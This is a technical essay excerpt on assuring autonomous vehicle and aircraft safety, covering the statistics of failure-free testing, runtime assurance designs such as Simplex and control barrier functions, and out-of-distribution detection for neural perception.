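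*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than that, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same test would take only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

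These figures are minimums because they assume the cars have no failures during the test. If the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, a company must drive them 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate their death rate to within 20%. If they are 20% safer, it needs 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, and if they are 5% safer, it needs 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

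Companies have since driven much further than that hypothetical fleet. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), Waymo reported passing 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026. But it drove them in cities where it had already deployed the cars, so most of this evidence came too late to inform the decision to release them.

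### Targets too strict to test

The most often quoted requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because many aircraft fly for many years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if a critical system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in that system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

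*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the stricter case of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. The NASA engineers calculated that even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli then considered whether testers could reach the target faster by fixing each bug they found. In an earlier experiment, a program had failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. They extended this trend and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. That estimate optimistically assumes that the trend continues and that every repair works.

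Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion from a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. If an observer with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, a one in ten chance of another 9,000, and about a one in a thousand chance of another million. The observer must already have seen a billion hours without failure for the program to have an even chance of another billion.

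Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so testers cannot simply keep the confidence they had in the system before the repair.

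Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence available. They reject other engineers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They add that cheap computing now allows very extensive simulated testing, so the doubt shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking program detects failures.

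### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three does not account for what engineers knew about the car before testing it. A Bayesian assessor can include that knowledge as a prior, a distribution that gives the probability of each possible failure rate. But when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then assume the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

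*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that can be compared directly with RAND's. The assessors are 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, and want to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as one. They have no firm view on where the remaining 10% of probability lies. In the least favourable case, the car either only just meets the 100-times goal or is only just worse than a human driver. The second possibility is the worst because driving is least likely to expose a car that is barely too dangerous.

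The assessors start with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is the safe one, and need 19 to 1. The clean record therefore has to be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely from the safe car as from the dangerous one. After n clean miles this ratio is

e^(n × (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰))

which reaches 2.1 at about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessors start with only 10% confidence, the ratio has to reach 171, which takes 476 million miles.

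The saving depends much more on the prior than on the driving. Those 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, and assessors who began at 95% would need no miles. The initial 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a person therefore needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. These sources are reasonable, but the case for a learned driving system would have to rest mainly on the backup, because engineers cannot yet verify the learned part in the same way.

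The method is also easy to misuse, because no single prior is the worst case for every claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, study the claim that software will handle its next m demands without failure. The worst case for this claim is a failure rate high enough to create a real risk of failure during those demands, but low enough that earlier tests missed it. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing one claim's worst-case prior for another will give an answer that is too optimistic.

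### Estimating how many surprises are new

Engineers cannot tell from a low failure rate whether the next surprise will be a repeat or something new. While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance that it will be new. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of event types seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a robotaxi company has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 120 types have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

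This works because the next event is in almost the same position as the last event in a shuffled log, provided that all events are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) specifies. That last event has a 120 in 10,000 chance of being new compared with the other 9,999, because 120 events in the log are of a type that appears only once. The worst-case error in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) implies a typical error of at most about 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 events, however common or rare the types are.

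Software testers use the estimate too. *STADS* (2018) treats a program's behaviours as species that a tester discovers, and uses the estimate to bound the risk that remains when automated testing has found no errors. The bound covers only inputs that the testing tool could have generated. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the idea to learned models. These may need many examples of a situation before they handle it reliably, so the paper estimates how often a model will meet situations that are too rare in its data or missing from it.

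The result depends on how people define a type. If the company files every event with a pedestrian under "pedestrian", few types will occur only once. If it also records clothing, weather and direction of travel, many more types will occur only once, and with enough detail every event becomes unique and the estimate rises to 100%. It is sensible to group events that the car would handle in the same way, but engineers often don't know in advance which events those are, especially for a learned system.

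The 1.2% also doesn't determine how many types are still unseen. There could be 120 types that each make up one event in 10,000, or 12,000 types that each make up one in a million. In the first case, another 10,000 events would include about 76 of the unseen types and cut the share of new events to 0.44%. In the second, they would include about 119, and the share would fall only to 1.19%.

### Koopman's two fleets

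Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, bases a well-known argument on this difference. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines two cases in which cars meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Treated as two fleets, A and B, they compare as follows:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of causes | 100 | 100,000 |
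| Each cause occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Causes seen in a billion miles | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| After fixing ten causes | 1.11 million | 1.0001 million |
| After fixing every cause seen | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

Fixing ten causes removes 10% of fleet A's surprises but only 0.01% of fleet B's. Fleet B has a heavy tail, meaning that a huge number of very rare causes together account for much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving the cars and fixing each failure may never be enough to make such a fleet acceptably safe. The cars would also need some way to recognise a surprise and stay safe during it.

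A company could use the Good–Turing estimate to tell fairly early which kind of fleet it has. After the first 100 surprises, fleet A would have about 37 causes seen exactly once, and fleet B nearly 100.

The two-fleet argument is a reason not to expect the measured rate of surprises to improve, though it is sometimes taken as a reason not to measure the rate at all. The two fleets are equally dangerous today, and if one surprise per million miles were acceptable, both would be acceptable. The heavy tail matters when a company releases cars that are not yet safe enough and promises that experience will make them safe enough.

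Even then, the arithmetic assumes that each repair removes one cause, while a good repair may remove a whole family of them. Koopman's team once found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. Adding those scenes might help with raincoats, work vests and much else. If ten repairs each removed 1,000 of fleet B's causes, they would cut its surprises by 10%, the same reduction as in fleet A.

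Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, is less hopeful about repairs. Retraining does not always correct the behaviour it targets, as when a school district tried to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. New causes of surprises also keep appearing. How heavy the tail is remains an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a 2018 slide.

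### When past mileage misleads

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, but driverless cars change often. Jang, writing about insurance, treats each software release as an abrupt change in the risk and expects a new city to differ from the old ones. Jang's data cover about 116 million miles by Waymo cars in four US metropolitan areas. In the model's estimate of the crash rate for each area, the area's own record gets a weight of only 12% to 46%, and the rest comes from pooled experience.

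Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra driving a new version would need. In their example, the old version has completed 69 million clean miles. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, far more than the old version needed. A small doubt about an update can therefore remove most of the benefit of past driving.

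Miles also have to be independent, but cars that share software and streets can fail together. Koopman gives the example of a power cut in which many robotaxis need help from remote staff at once. For that hazard, the relevant count is the number of power cuts, not miles driven. After three power cuts without a death, the exact version of the rule of three gives (1 − p)³ = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of a death in the next power cut is 63%. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can change a reliability estimate significantly.

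Someone also has to notice and record the events. If a company records only half of them, the upper bound after a clean record doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Unreported human crashes bias the comparison the other way, because they make human drivers look safer than they are. Kalra and Paddock put the rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about 382 when they allow for unreported ones. The human benchmark also changes over time, with the death rate falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Some developers instead count disengagements, when a human driver takes over, because these are far more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

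The most doubtful assumption is that unseen types of event are no worse than those already seen. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. The sample will probably not include the grand prize, which matters more than any other. Severe crashes are similarly rare and important. Developers also fix the worst problems they see, which leaves the unseen ones without any specific protection. If 1.2% of events are new and they do, on average, 100 times as much harm as familiar ones, they account for about 55% of all harm.

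A company can avoid part of this problem by counting deaths, since the count then measures harm. But the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often fatal events occur, not on how many people die in each. Driving 275 million miles without a death doesn't limit how many people could die if a faulty software update reached every car in the fleet on the same night.

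## The case for enforcing safe limits during operation

A company that updates its software every month may never collect enough miles on the latest version to show that it is safe. Runtime assurance avoids this problem by enforcing safety while the system runs. Engineers specify conditions that must never occur, such as a car being too close to an obstacle to stop, and add a monitor that overrides the main controller before such a condition arises. The monitor intervenes in the same way whether the controller misread a sign, learned the wrong behavior in training or was broken by an update, so engineers do not need to know the cause of the failure.

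*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that checking the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check when the controller changes. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech, depends on this because it lets outsiders submit code to drive its small robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. Staff could not realistically verify every program beforehand, so a filter alters the programs' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

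### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known design, Simplex, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified that it is safe.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and only has to keep the system safe.
- The decision module, which engineers also verify, chooses which controller is in charge.

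The decision module has to act early. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish states that are acceptable now from a smaller set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system acceptable indefinitely.

Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a switching condition with two parts. At each check, the advanced controller may stay in charge until the next one only if:

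- every state that the system could reach before the next check is acceptable, and
- every state that it could be in at the next check is recoverable.

If either part of the check fails, the backup takes over immediately. It can still succeed because the previous check established that the current state would be recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe from one check to the next, provided that the module's predictions are right. The states the system "could reach" must include those resulting from any command the advanced controller might issue, since no one can guarantee how that controller will behave. Some designs return control to the advanced controller as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a person to reset the system.

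### A stopping-distance example

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the decision module checks every half second. The distance the car needs is:

braking: v²/2b = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

travel before the next check: v × t = 20 × 0.5 = 10 m

The advanced controller may therefore continue only while the obstacle is more than 50 m away. This limit is enough only if the car does not speed up before the next check. If it could accelerate at 3 m/s², it might be doing 21.5 m/s by then, and the limit would have to be about 57 m. More frequent checks reduce the distance the car travels between them. With ten checks a second, a car at a steady 20 m/s travels only 2 m from one to the next.

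Suppose the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 1.5 m/s². Braking alone then takes 20²/(2 × 1.5), or about 133 m. If the obstacle is just over 50 m away at one check, the module lets the car continue. Half a second later it switches to the backup, which brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the obstacle at nearly 17 m/s (60 km/h). The monitor was designed to protect the car whenever the software failed to brake, whatever the cause, but its designers had assumed a dry road. The monitor's model is therefore also a design envelope, and the car can encounter conditions outside it.

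If the designers assumed ice at all times, a car with 50 m of clear road ahead would be limited to about 41 km/h, even on a dry road. They could instead let the car update the model as it drives. A version of Simplex for self-driving vehicles does this when the car's behaviour departs from the safe range or the measured uncertainty grows too large, and its developers tested it on AutoRally, a robotic research car. Updating the model should help on a road that is slippery throughout, but it helps less with a single patch of ice. At 20 m/s, the monitor must account for the ice 143 m before the obstacle, and the car may not have driven on it by then.

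A mathematical proof can expose mistakes in the reasoning, but it does not remove this difficulty. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a proof-checking program to verify Simplex designs for drones while treating the advanced controller as a black box. In one example, a drone must not get too close to the one it is following. While working on the proof, the NASA researchers discovered that it needed an upper limit on the time between checks. If the drones' speeds can differ by up to 6 m/s and the follower brakes at 3 m/s², the limit is two seconds. The proof assumes that the braking figure is correct, so it would not reveal an error in that figure.

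### Reachable sets

A monitor can allow for some uncertainty by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. The reachable set contains every state the system could be in after a given time, for all the commands and disturbances the model permits. If the car's speed is between 19 and 21 m/s and its brakes achieve between 4 and 5 m/s², it will stop somewhere between 36 and 55 m ahead. The backup is safe only if the road is clear for the full 55 m.

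Exact reachable sets are often too hard to compute for complicated machines. Programs instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one, so the error leads to braking too early rather than too late. Engineers can do most of this computation in advance and store a map of the safe states, or the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre repeatedly during operation. Hobbs and colleagues consider simulation more practical for complex systems and changing surroundings. But its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

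### Control barrier functions

Simplex can be rough on passengers, since the car drives normally until it reaches the limit and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the system's state x that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. A filter then permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

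where α is a positive constant. When h is large, the system may approach the limit quickly. When h is zero, h may not fall any further, so the system cannot cross the limit. From among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one nearest to what the main controller requested.

For the car, h can be the spare distance: the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance, or d − v²/2b. If u is the commanded acceleration, with braking negative, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b), and the condition becomes:

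u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Here is what happens at 20 m/s with α = 0.5 per second, if the driving software asks to accelerate at 1 m/s²:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest permitted u | Command sent to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | +5 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

A larger α makes the filter act later and more sharply.

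The hard part is finding a suitable h. It must always permit at least one command that the machine can carry out. Spare distance qualifies because full braking always satisfies the condition. The plain distance to the obstacle would not work because its rate of change is −v whatever the software commands at that instant, and the condition would therefore not restrict the command. For a machine with many moving parts, engineers may be able to prove only a small region safe, and the filter then forbids much harmless behaviour.

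### Backups that nobody has verified

Some machines have no simple backup. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, and the best available way to avoid several other aircraft may itself be a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the requirement to verify the backup in advance. Their version works as follows:

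1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller extends that command into a complete plan.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the system stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as parked at the roadside.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, it continues with the last plan it accepted.

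The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, even if both controllers make mistakes. The decision module and its model still have to be correct.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In one, robots spaced around a circle had to cross to the opposite side without colliding. The researchers deliberately weakened the controllers by cutting their calculations short. With 12 robots, the module fell back on a stored plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units; the required minimum was 1.7.

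The other simulation used F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system handles one intruder at a time, and the researchers adapted it to larger groups. They required the fighters to stay at least 1,500 feet apart horizontally.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
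|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft keep closer to their intended routes. With 15, the aircraft circled as if in a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. This is strong evidence that a checked plan can make unreliable controllers safe, but weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the module predicted the flights with the same model the researchers used to simulate them. A margin of half a foot is enough only if the prediction is almost perfect. Every aircraft also followed the agreed plan, which an outside aircraft passing through might not do.

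### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation has gone furthest in turning these ideas into rules. ASTM International (2021) describes runtime assurance for aircraft in its standard F3269. A safety monitor watches a "complex function", such as a learned controller, and its effect on the aircraft. If the function misbehaves or steers the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more broadly.

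The commercial hope behind the standard, according to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), is that if regulators accept the monitor, developers could keep improving the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified each time. ASTM International is more cautious and does not claim that the standard covers every safety concern. NASA has tested the principle on small drones. In those tests, described by Ancel (2024), a system independent of the autopilot estimated the risk during flight and could start a contingency manoeuvre, either automatically or through the pilot.

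The most convincing record comes from crewed fighter aircraft. Before the US Air Force introduced its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014, it estimated that flying a working aircraft into the ground caused 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, lists causes that include pilots passing out under high acceleration, losing their sense of direction, fixating on a target and task overload. Whatever the cause, Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict where a recovery would take the aircraft. If that path comes too close to the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

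In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS acted at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, little more than three seconds from impact at that rate of descent.

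By May 2020 the system had saved 10 pilots and nine F-16s, according to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, whose count Defence Blog reproduced. At the time, more than 600 of the Air Force's F-16s carried it, and the F-35 had received it in 2019.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore measured how late pilots would pull up on their own, in a 1995 study where pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained for a successful recovery.

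Auto GCAS supports the main claim of runtime assurance, since one limit covers causes as different as unconsciousness and distraction. But avoiding the ground is unusually well suited to the method, because the ground does not move, the Air Force has mapped it, and engineers know exactly how an F-16 pulls up. The method is harder to apply to a driverless car, which has to keep clear of people whose next movements it can only estimate.

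### Limits that are hard to write down

Some limits are easy to recognise but hard to write as an equation. A person can see that a robot has spilled a bag of sweets, but would struggle to define a spill in terms of positions and speeds. In 2025, Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy proposed latent safety filters for such cases. They train a world model, a neural network that predicts from camera images how a scene will change after each command. They also train a classifier to recognise failures in the model's internal representation of the scene. The filter computes which states would lead to failure and replaces commands that would take the robot there. In their experiments, it helped a robot arm avoid spilling a bag's contents or toppling objects, whether a learned program or a person was controlling the arm.

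A world model can be wrong about inputs unlike its training data, much as the braking model was wrong on ice. Later in 2025, Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy made the filter treat unfamiliarity itself as a hazard. They estimate how uncertain the world model's predictions are, use data to set a threshold, and have the filter avoid states where the uncertainty exceeds it, as it would avoid a known failure. This can protect a robot from hazards that nobody has labelled, but it also rules out new situations that are harmless. Like other monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, it works only if the estimated uncertainty rises when the model is wrong.

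### What the guarantee depends on

Supporters of runtime assurance accept that it depends on three things: the right limits, accurate sensing and a backup that works.

A monitor enforces only the limits that someone has given it, and those limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. A system that handles the most urgent danger first may save the aircraft by crossing the boundary. Supporters of monitors reply, as defenders of STPA do, that unacceptable outcomes are easier to list than their causes. That is a good answer for vehicles, where most of the worst outcomes involve hitting something or losing control, but it is less reassuring for an AI model that sends messages and edits files, because the harm depends on what the messages and files mean, which no instrument measures.

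The monitor also needs accurate information about the system's state. Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation signal could make it roll upside down and pull towards the ground. This prevents a false recovery but leaves the pilot without protection. Engineers usually address this problem by using several sensors that fail in different ways. Cofer describes a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. Separate monitors estimate the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system relies on whichever is most trustworthy at the time. When the developers deliberately trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft before it strayed too far. Snow over the centre line could mislead both the network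 and the image-processing monitor, but not GPS. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are simpler to verify than the learned part. They could for taxiing, but recognising a pedestrian may be as hard for the monitor as for the software it checks.

Finally, the backup has to work when the system needs it. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover that must never run out of power. Its backup retraces the path to the last charging station, so the decision module switches while the battery still holds enough energy for the return trip. In one run it switched with the battery at 29.07 out of 100, and the rover arrived with 0.07 left. The proof depends on 15 assumptions about the rover and its surroundings, including that the rover can stop instantly and that obstacles never move. A branch falling across the path could strand the rover. Designers can add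 larger margins, provide several backups or keep a recently checked plan in reserve, as Black-Box Simplex does. None of these measures helps if the backup works but still causes harm, as when a car stops safely in front of an ambulance.

Even an imperfect backup can make a strict safety target much easier to test. Suppose the advanced controller alone would cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 hours. To meet aviation's target of less than one per billion hours, the monitor and backup together must fail less than once per 100,000 times they are needed. By the rule of three, engineers could show this with 300,000 realistic trials with no failures, instead of three billion hours of flight. The calculation assumes the backup is no more likely to fail when it is needed than in the trials. Ice violates this assumption for a self-driving car, because it makes the software more likely to need the backup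 and the brakes less effective.

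## The case for detecting unfamiliar situations

A runtime monitor can keep a car from getting too close to an obstacle only if something has detected the obstacle. In many driverless cars and drones, a neural network detects obstacles in camera images, and no engineer can write an equation for when an image is too strange for the network. Supporters of out-of-distribution detection want the system to recognise such images itself. It could then switch to a backup controller or ask a person for help, even in a situation nobody had foreseen.

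Engineers cannot rely on counting a network's mistakes, because a running system rarely has the right answers to compare its outputs with. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, that engineers therefore often watch for changes in the data as a substitute.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An input can be unfamiliar to a network even when the system is inside its operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic sign detector for European cars. Unlike a Chinese sign, a rare European sign is inside the car's domain, but the network may not have learned it if only a few training images show it. The way developers train the network may also prevent it from learning a sign.

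Researchers distinguish changes in appearance from changes in content. In a covariate shift, the same objects look different, as when a network trained on daytime images has to work at night or a loose camera vibrates. In a semantic shift, the scene contains something new, such as a type of vehicle absent from the training data. Most research deals with semantic shifts, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). These categories best fit a classifier with a fixed list of classes. They are harder to apply to a language model trained on much of the public internet, because a request can be new as a whole even when every part of it is familiar.

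### A test on runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three groups according to what they examine:

- Domain monitors check whether the system is within its stated operating conditions, often using other sensors such as GPS. They mostly apply simple rules, which engineers can verify.
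- Input monitors compare an input with the training data before the network processes it.
- Model monitors look for signs of a mistake in the network's internal values or output.

The researchers built all three types of monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against a standard approach path. The input monitor measured four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected the image if any was extreme compared with the training images. The model monitor recorded the range of values in the network's last layer during correct detections, and rejected detections whose values fell outside that range.

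They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. A detection was correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true one was at least 70% of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The results below are percentages of all test images:

| Monitors | Safety gain (errors rejected) | Residual hazard (errors accepted) | Availability cost (correct results rejected) |
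|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that they complement each other. But they also rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. Only the model monitor was clearly selective. The network was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected, compared with 21% for the input monitor and 22% for the domain monitor. The domain monitor's rejections are easier to defend, since the system is not meant to operate in the conditions it flags, even when the network is right.

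The researchers then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images, and the monitors' ranking changed. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the model monitor caught only 4.7 percentage points of those errors. The input monitor caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. Under a moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the input monitor caught only 6.0 percentage points of those errors, presumably because this blur hardly changes the four properties it measures.

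Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. They deliberately used a simple input monitor, so a more sophisticated one might perform better. Most methods called out-of-distribution detectors are model monitors in this scheme, because they use values from inside the network. An unusual value there may come from an unusual image or from a flaw in the network, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two causes.

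### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the network's own confidence. Suppose that a network recognises pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and that its raw outputs for an image are 5, 2 and 1. The usual formula, softmax, converts them into probabilities:

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) = 148.4 / 158.5 ≈ 0.94 for a pedestrian

A low top probability suggests an unfamiliar image, but the probabilities of the three classes always add up to one, even if the image shows a cow. They also depend only on the differences between the outputs, so outputs of 1, −2 and −3 give the same 0.94, although the evidence for every class is much weaker. The energy score reflects this weaker evidence. It is the logarithm of the sum of the outputs' exponentials, which is 5.07 for the earlier outputs and 1.07 for these.

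Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. Before its final output, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance compares an image's features x with the average μ for a class, and allows for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records that variation. If two features vary independently, D² is the sum of the squared differences, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose pedestrians average 10 on one feature and 20 on another, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image with values of 13 and 25 is three standard deviations from the average on the first feature and one on the second, so D² = 3² + 1² = 10. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

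Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. If five networks each put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.5, they all rate the image as ambiguous. If they instead give 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the training data evidently did not determine how to treat such an image. An ensemble of five needs about five times the computing power of one network, and its members can all be confidently wrong about the same image because they learned from the same examples.

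### From a score to an alarm

A score of 10 means little by itself, and a conformal p-value gives it a scale. Engineers set aside normal examples that they did not use for training and count how many score at least as high as the new input. With 999 normal examples, 4 of which score at least as high:

p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 5/1000 = 0.005

The extra one in each bracket counts the new input itself. If that input is as normal as the other 999, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance of a p-value of 0.005 or less is at most 0.5%. A system that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less will therefore give a false alarm on at most 1% of normal inputs, averaged over the possible sets of examples.

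The 1% guarantee holds however good or bad the score is. Even a detector that scored images at random would meet it, while catching only about 1% of unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee also requires the 999 examples to represent normal operation. If they were all taken in summer, the first snowfall may set off an alarm on almost every image. That is reasonable if the network has never seen snow, but a nuisance if it handles snow well.

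Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a system that checks every camera image. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a 1% rate produces about 360 false alarms an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of those, it will raise only about three correct alarms an hour, and fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct.

Reducing false alarms to one an hour would require a threshold of 1/36,000 and at least 35,999 normal examples, because the smallest possible p-value with n examples is 1/(n + 1). A stricter threshold also misses more unfamiliar inputs. In practice the alarms would come in bursts, since successive frames look alike. If each burst lasted two seconds, 360 false alarms an hour would cause 18 interruptions. The system could wait for several alarms in a row, but a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres during five frames, and a persistent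 false alarm would still pass this check.

### Near and far novelty

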